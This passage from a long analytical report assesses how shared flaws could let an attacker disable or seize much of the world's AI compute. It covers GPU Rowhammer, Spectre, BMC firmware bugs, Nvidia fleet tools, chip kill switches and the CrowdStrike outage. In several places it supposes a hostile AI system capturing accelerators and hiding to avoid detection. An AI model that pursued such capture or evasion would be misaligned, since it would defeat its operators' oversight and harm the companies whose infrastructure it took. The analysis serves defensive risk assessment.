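GPUThor did not test an A100. The only HBM card it tested was the A30, a smaller data-centre GPU of the same generation, and no bits flipped. No bits flipped on the A10, L4 or L40 either, which are server GPUs with GDDR memory. The remark about the A100 comes from the paper's discussion of newer safeguards. The A100 can confine a detected memory error to the program that triggered it, which makes it harder to crash other people's work. However, its ECC has the same strength as the A6000's, so three flips in one group could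 get past it too. An attacker would first have to flip those bits in the A100's HBM, and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor flipped even one bit in that type of memory. Nvidia has also reported no flips on cards with HBM2e, a later version of HBM, according to The Next Web.

These negative results apply only to existing attacks. The highest published bit-flip rate on an A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in 13 months, with no change to the card. *GPUHammer* suggests that the H100 is probably safe because its memory chips have an extra layer of error correction, which hides single flips. *GPUThor* (Lin et al.) points out that attackers have already beaten this kind of protection in ordinary computer memory. A working attack on HBM would not be surprising, but the A6000 results don't show how many HBM accelerators it would affect.

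The Toronto team planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026. The release is unconfirmed, and no attack using the code is publicly known.

Nvidia now advises owners to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and review which customers share a GPU. OSG, which passed this advice on to its members in August 2026, warned that ECC alone is not enough and that a driver update cannot fully fix the problem. It also noted that GPUThor has no CVE. Security tools that search for CVEs may miss it, so administrators have to check their memory type and settings themselves. A complete repair requires new memory with stronger error correction or better counting of how often each row opens.

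### How far a memory flaw could spread

The cards on which bits have flipped are too slow to make up much of the world's AI computing power. H100-equivalents are based on peak 8-bit speed, and by that measure one H100 is as fast as about six A6000s. To capture half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, an attacker would have needed more than 60 million A6000s, far more than Nvidia can plausibly have sold.

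An attack on HBM would be much more serious, because rival accelerators use memory from the same few manufacturers. By most market estimates, SK Hynix alone supplied more than half of the world's HBM in 2025. If all of its HBM had a flaw, close to half of the world's accelerators might have it, or more than half if other manufacturers' memory had the same weakness.

One attack program would not work on every rival product that has the flaw. The Toronto team had to discover how Nvidia GPUs combine and order memory requests before it could open a row often enough for the attack to work. TPUs handle memory differently, so an attacker would need to repeat that research for them and might find that TPU programs cannot control memory closely enough.

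As with a driver flaw, the attacker would also have to run a program on each accelerator. A customer who rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU would normally gain control of only that virtual machine, because the driver that GPUBreach corrupts runs inside it.

Two cards of the same model also have different weak cells, so a Rowhammer attacker has to search each card for bits that will flip in a useful place. The Slammer worm, by contrast, could use identical code on every victim. The need to search does not rule out a large attack, because a program could search thousands of cards in parallel. The search gives operators some warning, since it causes many errors that ECC corrects and counts. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and never records the most dangerous ones.

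### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and working ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work still leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect those traces by timing its reads of different pieces of memory.

Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. The program asked for data it had no right to see, and the processor fetched and used the data before it finished checking the program's rights. The processor then cancelled the work, but the program could infer the data from the cache. Spectre instead caused the processor to guess wrongly which instructions would come next, so that another program, the kernel or the hypervisor briefly processed its own secret data in a way that left traces for the attacker.

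Meltdown affected nearly every Intel processor made since 1995 and a few based on designs from the British company Arm, but no AMD processors. Spectre affected Intel, AMD and Arm-based processors. Almost every cloud server had at least one of the flaws, and a paying customer could exploit them on many of those servers. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, showed that a program inside a virtual machine could use Spectre to read the host's memory at about 1,500 bytes a second.

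Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other research teams found them independently. The companies kept the flaws secret for seven months while they and the largest cloud providers prepared fixes. Google said it had protected its cloud services by December 2017. When the news broke on 3 January 2018, six days earlier than planned, Amazon said only a small single-digit percentage of its cloud's virtual machines still lacked protection. Microsoft had updated most of its cloud and brought forward the restarts the rest needed. Smaller providers such as Scaleway and Packet did not have the same head start, and pooled what they could learn in a chat group.

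Software updates made the flaws much harder to exploit but could not remove them. Operating-system makers stopped Meltdown by moving most of the kernel's memory out of the reach of ordinary programs. Defending against Spectre required changes to many programs, as well as new microcode, the firmware inside a processor. Intel's rushed first microcode update made some computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January the company asked customers to stop installing it.

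The repairs also slowed computers down. In Intel's own tests on servers, common calculations lost 0% to 2% of their speed, while some storage tasks lost up to 25%. Programs that constantly call the kernel slowed down the most.

No mass exploitation of either flaw is publicly known. By the end of January 2018, the German testing laboratory AV-TEST had collected 139 samples of code related to the flaws, but most appeared to be experiments. The lack of known attacks is less reassuring than it seems, because an attack that only reads memory leaves few traces in ordinary logs, and because criminals had easier ways to steal passwords.

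Researchers kept disclosing related flaws, including Foreshadow in 2018, ZombieLoad in 2019, Retbleed in 2022 and Downfall in 2023. Each affected a different range of processors and needed its own fixes. Intel began selling processors with built-in protection against Meltdown in late 2018, but protection against Spectre still depends partly on software.

### What carries over to AI chips

Every accelerator needs a host processor, so another flaw like Spectre could be present in servers with Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips alike. Such a flaw would meet the condition of presence better than any known accelerator flaw. But Meltdown and Spectre only let attackers read data, not stop a machine or change its memory. An attacker might have read an administrator's password, but using it to take over a server would have been a separate step with separate defences. Rowhammer can change memory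 directly, and a Rowhammer attack that worked on HBM could cause any of the three harms.

The success of 2018 also depended on luck. The people who found the flaws told the manufacturers instead of attacking anyone, and software could block most of the danger. If an attack on HBM had no good software defence, cloud companies could still stop customers from sharing accelerators and refuse to run outsiders' code on their own fleets. This would protect against many malicious customers, but not against a hostile AI system that a company had already allowed to write programs for its accelerators.

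Even a successful repair could slow the chips. If it slowed every accelerator by 10%, as ECC can on an A6000, the lost computing capacity at the end of 2025 would have equalled about 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using. All the companies would lose capacity at about the same time, although they would keep control of their chips.

Growth would gradually reduce the share of accelerators with a physical flaw. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI's figures on recent additions suggest, and all new chips are free of the flaw, old chips will provide half of the total computing power after nine months and a quarter after eighteen, even if nobody scraps any. Getting a corrected design into production would take longer, because memory makers need years to develop a new generation of HBM. Until it arrives, every new accelerator could have the flaw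 too.

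## Management controllers and other remote control channels

Management controllers let a few administrators run thousands of servers remotely. By design, they provide the kind of powers that an attacker might otherwise gain through driver or memory flaws, so an attacker who can pass as an administrator may need no other flaw. The danger extends beyond Nvidia hardware, because servers with TPUs, Trainium chips and AMD GPUs also need remote management.

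### What an attacker gains from a controller

The American company AMI makes MegaRAC, one of the most widely used BMC firmware products. Administrators can use it to control a server's power, deploy applications and reinstall the operating system, according to TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*. For a reinstall, the controller typically presents a file to the server as if it were a USB drive and starts the server from it. An attacker can use the same method to start the server from their own operating system. Security programs on the host cannot block this because the controller works beneath them.

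Rainforest's *CVE-2024-54085* warns that reinstalling the operating system does not remove malware from the controller. A reinstall overwrites the server's drives, but the controller keeps its firmware on a separate memory chip. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that infected the controllers of HPE servers and repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. iLOBleed also blocked firmware updates while making them appear to succeed.

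Changes to a controller can also remain after a customer returns the server. In 2019 Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the controller's firmware, returned the server, and found the change still there when it rented the same server again. IBM then began overwriting controller firmware between customers.

An attacker can disable a server by erasing the controller's firmware and the firmware that starts the main processor. The owner would normally repair such damage through the controller, which no longer works, so a technician has to reprogram or replace the board by hand. Half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 equalled about 1.25 million servers with eight H100s each. If each repair took an hour, 10,000 technicians would need about 16 working days to repair that many servers. Voltage damage would take longer to repair because the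 owners would have to wait for new parts.

### CVE-2024-54085

The worst publicly known flaw in MegaRAC is in its Redfish interface. Redfish is a standard that lets administrators' programs control a server by sending web requests to its BMC. The BMC should require a password, but MegaRAC accepted requests without one if they came over the internal link from the server itself. According to Greenbone, a security company, the firmware identified these requests by a network address, which a sender can fake. An attacker could therefore get in without a password by sending one specially written request.

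The flaw received the maximum severity score, 10.0, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker could use it to install ransomware, alter firmware or make parts of the motherboard unusable. In March 2025, AMI released patches and Eclypsium, which had found the flaw, disclosed it. According to SecurityWeek, it resembled a MegaRAC flaw from 2023, and Eclypsium could not tell at the time whether AMI had patched the older flaw incompletely or made a new mistake.

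On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It gave US federal agencies until 16 July to apply the fix or stop using the product, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. CISA did not identify the attackers or say how many servers they had reached, so the listing doesn't show that the attacks were widespread.

Press reports often listed every major company that uses AMI's firmware, which made the flaw look more widespread than anyone had shown. SecurityWeek named eleven such companies, including Dell, Huawei, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. NVD also lists several NetApp products. Server makers adapt AMI's code and use different versions of it, so a company can be AMI's customer without selling vulnerable machines. But the flaw may be unconfirmed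 in a company's servers only because nobody had tested them. At least one confirmed model, HPE's Cray XD670, is an AI server with eight H100s.

### Who supplies the controllers

The Taiwanese company ASPEED supplies about 70% of the world's BMC chips, by the usual market estimates. Its main rival is Nuvoton, also from Taiwan, and HPE designs its own. The estimates cover servers of every kind, so ASPEED's share of AI computing power could be quite different.

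Firmware from different companies often runs on the same ASPEED chips. In January 2019 researchers disclosed Pantsdown (CVE-2019-6260), a flaw in two generations of these chips that could let software on a server read and change the memory of its management controller. It affected machines running firmware from AMI and Supermicro, as well as the open-source OpenBMC. An attacker usually needed administrator rights on the server first, and firmware makers could mostly fix the flaw by changing the chip's settings.

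There is no comparable market figure for firmware. Facebook, now Meta, started OpenBMC, and the Linux Foundation took it over in 2018 with support from Google, Microsoft, Intel and IBM. Dell and HPE mostly use their own firmware, although HPE's XD670 uses a different kind. Nvidia also uses more than one kind. It is an AMI customer, but the BMC in its GB200 rack-scale system has an ASPEED chip and runs firmware based on OpenBMC.

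If none of the five hyperscalers used AMI's firmware in their AI servers, a flaw in it could be present in at most 29% of the world's AI computing power. For the flaw to be present in half, the firmware would have to run on every AI server outside the five companies and on about 30% of theirs. This is possible because hyperscalers buy some finished servers. Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers* reports that over a dozen makers that supply big cloud and data-centre companies use AMI's firmware, though the servers they supply to those companies may not be AI servers.

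OpenBMC may therefore be the more important shared component, since some hyperscalers back it. A flaw disclosed in 2021 let an attacker bypass authentication in OpenBMC 2.9 and take full control of the machine. Each company chooses which parts of OpenBMC to include and adds its own, so a mistake in one part does not necessarily affect every company. Proprietary firmware has similar problems. In September 2025 the security company Binarly disclosed two flaws in Supermicro's controllers that could let an attacker with administrator rights bypass the signature check and install altered firmware.

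Nvidia's recent systems have another controller, on the board that holds the GPUs. CVE-2025-23337 affects this controller in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, and lets someone with administrator access to the BMC gain administrator access to the controller too, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337*. The flaw scored only 6.7, partly because the attacker must already control the BMC. An attacker could meet that requirement by first using another flaw to take over the BMC, so two flaws together can be more dangerous than their separate scores suggest.

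### How much a private network protects

The main defence is to isolate controllers on a private network, and this appears to keep most of them off the internet. AMI's MegaRAC firmware runs on millions of devices, but Eclypsium found only a little over 1,000 potentially vulnerable MegaRAC controllers that were reachable from the internet. Even if the total were only one million, that would be about 0.1%. A worm that spread only over the internet, as Slammer did, would miss nearly all of them.

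However, many attackers would start from inside a server. The MegaRAC flaw, as NVD describes it, involves the link between a server and its own controller, which a firewall on the management network does not protect. A customer who rents a whole server normally has administrator rights on it and may be able to use that link, as may an intruder who has taken over a host through a driver flaw. Some clouds have closed this path. For example, Amazon's Nitro security chip prevents the main processor from changing the server's firmware.

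An attacker who controls one BMC can try to reach the others on its network. Eclypsium told SecurityWeek that an attacker could make every controller on the same part of the network reboot its server continually, and that operators would have no way to stop it. Operators can limit this kind of attack by dividing the network into small sections or by blocking controllers from contacting one another. Administrators still need a computer that can reach all the controllers, and an attacker may target it instead. The NHN Cloud intruder compromised a management tool, but NHN Cloud has not said whether the tool could control BMCs.

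Each company has its own management network, so an attacker who captures Google's does not gain access to Amazon's. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and the other four hyperscalers own about 11.5% each on average. An attacker who captured all of Google's controllers would therefore probably need those of two or three more hyperscalers to reach half of the world's total. A shared flaw would make each break-in easier, but the attacker would still have to get inside each company.

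### Nvidia's fleet tools

Operators with thousands of servers use other software to send instructions to the controllers. One example, NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller (NICo), automates the management of bare-metal servers from installation to retirement. Customers rent these servers whole. On 22 September 2026 Nvidia disclosed 14 flaws in NICo, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). The worst, CVE-2026-65113, scored 9.8. It was a hard-coded credential, a password or key written into the software itself.

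Unlike an ordinary stolen password, which lets an attacker into one company's systems, a hard-coded credential is normally the same in every copy of the software. An attacker who extracts it from one copy can try it on all the others without writing an exploit or adapting to different hardware. Another of the 14 flaws was that NICo carried out an important function without requiring authentication. The flaws affected versions up to 1.9, and Nvidia fixed them in version 2.0.

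An attacker would still have to reach NICo over the network, and a careful operator keeps such a program as private as the controllers. The largest clouds also wrote their own software for this job long before NICo existed. The credential therefore mainly endangered smaller GPU clouds.

Nvidia's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) controls InfiniBand, a fast network that links GPU servers working on the same job. If it fails badly, a large training run can stop even though every GPU is healthy. Nvidia patched several flaws in UFM in August 2026, according to *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026). The most serious, with a severity score of 8.8, let a logged-in user gain more rights and perhaps run code. Nobody had confirmed any attacks.

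UFM had a hard-coded key too, but that flaw scored only 5.1, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24166* (2026). An attacker could use the key to extract information and perhaps gain more rights. Clusters that connect their GPUs with Ethernet do not need UFM, and Google and Amazon use their own network designs for TPUs and Trainium chips.

Nvidia's newer Fleet Intelligence tool shows operators where their GPUs are, monitors their health and checks their integrity with cryptography (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has described the tool's data as read-only, meaning that the service cannot change a GPU's settings. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require GPU clouds based outside the United States to use the tool, but it gave no start date.

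The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at that point. If all were B200s, 100,000 of them would supply about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The new rule will raise that share and put the same program on the machines of many competing companies. Even a program that only reads data can have a flaw that lets an attacker onto the host, or receive a faulty update from its maker.

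### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Supporters of tighter export controls have proposed a kill switch that would remotely disable smuggled GPUs. NVIDIA argued in August 2025 that any such control would be a single point of failure, and that good security relies on several layers of protection so that no one flaw can shut down a system. The company compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read protected messages. The government dropped the chip after researchers found flaws in its design.

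A kill switch in every chip would, by design, meet the conditions of presence, reach and speed. Designers could make abuse harder by requiring several organisations to sign each command. This would help against someone who stole one key, but less against a government that could compel all the signers.

Nvidia's argument also applies in part to powers it already has. A thief with the key that signs its GPU firmware could prepare firmware that ruins the chips, but would still have to get it onto each machine. A kill switch with its own network connection would remove that obstacle. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two Nvidia certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals used them to make malware look legitimate. Those certificates could not sign GPU firmware, but the theft shows that Nvidia can lose valuable signing secrets.

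### How location checks differ

The most prominent alternative is ping-based location verification. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

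*The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defends this method against Nvidia's objections. The group writes that a location check could locate a chip to within about 50 miles but could not stop the chip, slow it down or read its work. It says companies could add the check through a software update, under the owner's control, and quotes Nvidia's statement that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor.

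Other designs come closer to a kill switch. With geofencing, a chip would stop or slow down outside an approved area. Under offline licensing, which RAND researchers described in 2024, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence and would need a new one from time to time.

| Control | What it does | What an attacker could do by capturing the central system |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | People check the chips in person | Falsify records |
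| Location check | A server estimates where a chip is | Learn or falsify locations |
| Geofencing | A chip stops or slows outside an approved area | Stop chips by making them appear to be elsewhere |
| Offline licensing | A chip stops when its licence runs out | Stop chips gradually by withholding licences |
| Kill switch | A chip stops on command | Stop every chip at once |

Offline licensing would give owners some time to react. If each licence lasted 30 days and expiry dates were evenly spread, losing the licensing system would stop about 3% of the chips each day, and half would have stopped after 15 days. Shorter licences would leave less time. An attacker who stopped chips this way would cause an outage but would not gain control of them.

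Location checks therefore avoid the most dangerous feature of a kill switch, but still carry some risk. The Action Fund notes that they need no new hardware and rely on functions that GPUs already have. That rules out new flaws in the silicon, but the added software could still have some, and part of it has to answer messages from outside. A flaw in that part could give an attacker more power than the check was meant to provide. The risk would be smaller if the software ran with few privileges and contacted the servers itself instead of accepting incoming connections.

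Location checks may also catch fewer smugglers than their supporters hope. In *Tracking AI Chips*, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET judge that the checks could produce useful leads at a feasible cost but have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they cannot reliably distinguish between nearby data centres. They also do not show who is using a chip remotely, and a well-funded smuggler might make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

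CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before regulators choose one. It also prefers a system run by a certified third party to one run by a chip maker with a conflict of interest. Trying several methods would limit how far a mistake in any one of them could spread. If regulators then required a single method, chips from rival makers that previously had little code in common could end up running the same software.

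### Where US legislation stands

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use some way to detect whether advanced AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Location checks would be optional. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also lists on-site audits and certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

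The Action Fund says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only prevents officials from using the law to demand one. It does not ban a chip maker from adding one. Under the passage, nobody may interpret the law as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later decision to require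 Fleet Intelligence supports his account.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and he gave it on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Both chambers still had to pass the final text, and the president had to sign it.

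The committee's March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). It covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so chips that stay in the United States would not need the mechanism. A chip maker might still put the same location software in every GPU, because one version is cheaper to maintain than two. If the Commerce Department relied on inspections instead, the law would add no shared software.

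## The CrowdStrike outage as evidence of simultaneous failure

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines could not restart until someone repaired them. No attacker was involved. The crashed machines were office computers and ordinary servers, so the outage is evidence about AI clouds only to the extent that they run similar software and update it similarly.

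### How one file crashed a computer

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security agent that, on Windows, runs partly as a driver inside the kernel. CrowdStrike updates it by releasing new versions, which contain new code, and by sending out small data files, called channel files, which describe suspicious behaviour for the existing code to look for.

Channel File 291 described attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Windows notifies the driver when a program creates a named pipe. The driver gathers facts about the event and compares them with the patterns in the file. For each fact, a pattern contains either specific text or a wildcard, which matches anything.

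CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers. The definition of these patterns had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 facts. This did no harm while every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, because the sensor never needed to look there. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, and one of them had specific text in that field. The crash then happened in four steps:

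1. Windows notified the driver of a named pipe, and the driver prepared a list of 20 addresses, each showing where in memory it had stored one fact.
2. The new pattern called for the 21st entry in the list.
3. The code did not check how long the list was, so it read whatever came next in memory and treated it as an address.
4. That address did not lead to usable memory. The driver tried to read from it anyway, and Windows crashed.

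The mistake crashed the whole computer because the driver runs in the kernel. The driver also loads early during start-up to catch malware that starts early, so many computers crashed again each time their owners restarted them.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* says the mistake could cause an outage but could not let an attacker take control, because the driver only read from the wrong place in memory and did not write to it. CrowdStrike has an interest in that conclusion, though it says outside reviewers agreed.

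### Why testing missed it

The faulty code had been on customers' computers for almost five months before it crashed any of them.

| Date in 2024 | What CrowdStrike did | Why nothing crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Released sensor version 7.11, which contained the mismatch | The test patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| 5 March | Ran a stress test and sent customers the first pattern | The pattern had a wildcard there too |
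| 8 to 24 April | Sent three more patterns | So did these |
| 19 July | Sent two more, one with specific text in the 21st field | Windows computers crashed |

CrowdStrike also had an automatic checker for new channel files. It approved the July file because the checker and the file both relied on the definition, which had 21 fields, when the code supplied only 20 values. Running the file on a single Windows test machine would have exposed the mistake almost at once, but CrowdStrike stress-tested only the first pattern of each type and relied on the checker for the rest.

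### Why everyone received it at once

In a staged rollout, an update goes first to machines called canaries, which are often the company's own. Automatic reports show whether the canaries still work before the update goes to a larger group, and after each step the company can stop and restore the old version. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

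CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of the sensor, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that channel files went out separately so that the sensor could respond quickly to new attacks. The July file went to every Windows machine that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and was online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, even if the customer had chosen to delay new sensor versions.

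Releasing the code in stages did not prevent the outage, because the code did no harm until certain data triggered the fault. Google's cloud had a very similar failure on 12 June 2025. Google had added new code, region by region, to the system that checks whether customers' requests are allowed, but nothing in that rollout made the code run. Two weeks later, a policy record with blank fields triggered it, and Google's database copied the record to every region within seconds. The checking system crashed worldwide, and many requests to Google's cloud failed for hours. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, so the failure did not stop the accelerators attached to them.

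Companies can also have a good procedure and fail to follow it. Microsoft says in a blog post that Azure updates its machines in progressively larger batches and avoids updating paired regions, such as West Europe and North Europe, in the same batch. In November 2014 an engineer bypassed this procedure for a storage change that had already run on part of Azure for several weeks. The change contained a mistake that the earlier tests had not triggered, and storage failed in many regions at about the same time.

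### Damage and recovery

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. If that is right, an average of about 109,000 computers per minute received the file and crashed during the 78 minutes.

The damage was far greater than 1% suggests, because CrowdStrike's customers include many airlines, banks and hospitals. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), from Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, estimates direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It found that the outage affected 125 of those companies, including all six airlines, and expected insurers to cover 10% to 20% of the loss. Fortune (2024) reported two other estimates of insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker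 Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk analysts CyberCube.

Withdrawing the file did not fix most computers that had already crashed, because they could not stay on long enough to download a corrected one. GeekWire reported that somebody had to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file. On encrypted machines, they also had to type in a long recovery key. Delta Air Lines said its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and it cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

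By the afternoon of 29 July, Pacific time, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

Many people confused the outage with a failure in Azure the evening before. IsDown's *Outage in Azure* (2024) copies Microsoft's status notice, which dates the start of that failure to 21:56 UTC on 18 July, about six hours before CrowdStrike's update. Azure's storage machines accept requests only from servers on a list of known addresses. Futurum's *Microsoft’s Central US Azure Outage* reports that a routine update to that list went wrong, and that many servers in the Central US region lost access to their storage and restarted. The failure lasted about seven hours, so it briefly overlapped with the CrowdStrike outage, but the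 two were unrelated.

The Azure failure shows that a cloud company's own routine changes can cause an outage, even when no supplier is at fault. That outage affected only one region, while a policy change in February 2026 affected several, as Singal reported in Network World. The change blocked access to files that Azure needs to set up virtual machines, and customers had trouble starting new ones for more than ten hours. But such a mistake normally affects only the company's own machines, and no company owns half of the world's AI computing power.

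### What carries over to AI clouds

The CrowdStrike file reached almost every online Windows machine with a recent version of the company's Falcon sensor, and it took effect before operators could respond. More than 99% of Windows computers were unaffected, mainly because they did not have the sensor. Many of CrowdStrike's largest customers also escaped serious damage. Fortune reported that nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, or about 300 companies, used CrowdStrike's products, but Parametrix counted only 125 as affected. Some of the others may have used Falcon mainly on Mac or Linux machines, which the file did not crash.

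An automatic update can get past the barriers that would slow an attacker, because several rival AI companies could install the same security agent and let its maker update it. Such an update could stop most of the world's AI computing power only if the agent ran on most of it, which is unlikely because the largest cloud companies mostly write their own software for their hosts. In July 2024, Windows virtual machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft crashed because customers had installed CrowdStrike's Falcon agent inside them, but the hosts underneath kept running.

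However, a crash inside a customer's virtual machine still stops the work on any GPU attached to it. Large AI developers rent many of their accelerators, so a security agent could be in wide use among them even if no cloud company installed it.

AI servers mostly run Linux, so this file would not have harmed them. Running Linux is a weak protection in general, because security agents for Linux also have privileged access to the kernel. A better protection is that operators of GPU clusters usually decide when to install new drivers and firmware. A faulty Nvidia driver would reach the world's GPUs over weeks or months, and the operators who installed it first would warn the others. The danger is greater for data that a supplier can change without the operator's approval. CrowdStrike's customers also had control over new code, but the faulty file was a data update that this control did not cover.

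Repair would probably be easier in an AI data centre. Parametrix found that companies relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud systems. A cloud customer could detach the virtual disk of a crashed machine, attach it to a working one and delete the faulty file there. Administrators can also restart or reinstall GPU servers through their management controllers. There would be fewer machines to repair, too. Half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.25 million eight-H100 servers, about 15% of the number of machines that Microsoft estimated had crashed. An outage like CrowdStrike's would probably last days rather than months, unless it also disabled the management controllers or the network they use.

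An attacker who controlled a supplier's update system could do much more than crash machines. In 2020, spies whom the US government later identified as Russian hid malware in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program. Up to 18,000 organisations installed the update, but the spies used it to break further into only about a hundred companies and nine US agencies, and they stayed undetected for months. A hostile AI system trying to capture accelerators would have reason to avoid detection in the same way, because a visible crash makes operators look for the cause.

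### CrowdStrike's crashes on Linux

Falcon had already crashed Linux machines in the months before July 2024. TechSpot wrote that an April update crashed "all Debian Linux servers" at the same moment, referring to the servers of one civic technology lab, according to Neowin. They would not restart because the update did not work with the latest stable version of Debian, a free version of Linux. CrowdStrike took weeks to explain that its tests had not included that Debian setup.

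A similar problem turned up in Debian's public bug tracker that month. One user with repeated crashes wrote that his organisation ran Falcon on all its machines, which would explain why his home computer was fine. Blank (2024) closed the report, *Bug#1069642*, and told users not to come back "with machines in this state". Debian's volunteers could not fix another company's code inside their kernel.

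In May 2024 Falcon began crashing servers after their owners upgraded to version 9.4 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux or its free equivalent, Rocky Linux. Red Hat's crash record shows that Falcon was loading an eBPF program at the time. Linux uses eBPF to run small programs in the kernel after checking that they are safe, and the crash happened in the checking code. Users in *Crowdstrike*, a discussion on Rocky Linux's forum, got around the problem by switching Falcon from eBPF to its own kernel module. Moving a security agent out of the kernel therefore removes some risks but not all, because the agent still relies on the kernel to do privileged work.

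Problems continued after 2024. Simpson (2025), in *Kernel Panics Caused by CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor on Rocky Linux*, traces crashes on servers running containers to a Falcon module that corrupted the kernel's memory. Broadcom found a similar fault in its own Symantec agent, where a kernel module crashed Red Hat 9.7 machines by trying to change a processor setting that the kernel protects.

Most of these crashes happened only with a particular combination of agent and kernel versions. Because operators use different versions and upgrade at different times, the crashes did not cause a worldwide outage. But all the servers in one GPU cluster often run the same versions, so a bad combination could stop the whole cluster, as one stopped every server in the civic technology lab.

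### Security agents on GPU servers

CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Microsoft and Trend Micro all sell security agents for Linux servers that run containers, and there are free ones such as Falco. Companies seldom say which of these they use on their GPU servers. Some operators of training clusters have good reason to use none, because an agent takes processor time and one crashed server can interrupt a job running on thousands of GPUs. They can monitor the network and the cluster's entry points instead. Servers that run many customers' containers need an agent more, because the customers may attack one another.

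Security software can also run on Nvidia's BlueField data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. DOCA Argus, which Nvidia announced in April 2025, runs on this card and looks for attacks by examining the host's memory from outside. Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Trend Micro have also adapted products to run on BlueField.

A crash in one of these products would not bring down the host's kernel, but it could cut the server off from part of its network or storage, which can stop a training job even if every GPU is healthy. Using products from several security companies would add only limited diversity, because they would all depend on the same Nvidia card and firmware.

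Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool could become the most widely shared agent once Nvidia requires it at foreign GPU clouds. The CrowdStrike outage is a reason to ask whether Nvidia can change the tool's code or settings without the operator's approval, and whether it sends changes to a few clouds first.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of facts the sensor supplies and added the missing check on the length of the list. It also began testing every new pattern, not just the first of each type. It now releases new patterns to canaries and then to progressively larger groups, waiting after each step. Customers can choose when and where to accept them. In 2025 it added a function that detects repeated crashes and starts the sensor in a safe mode.

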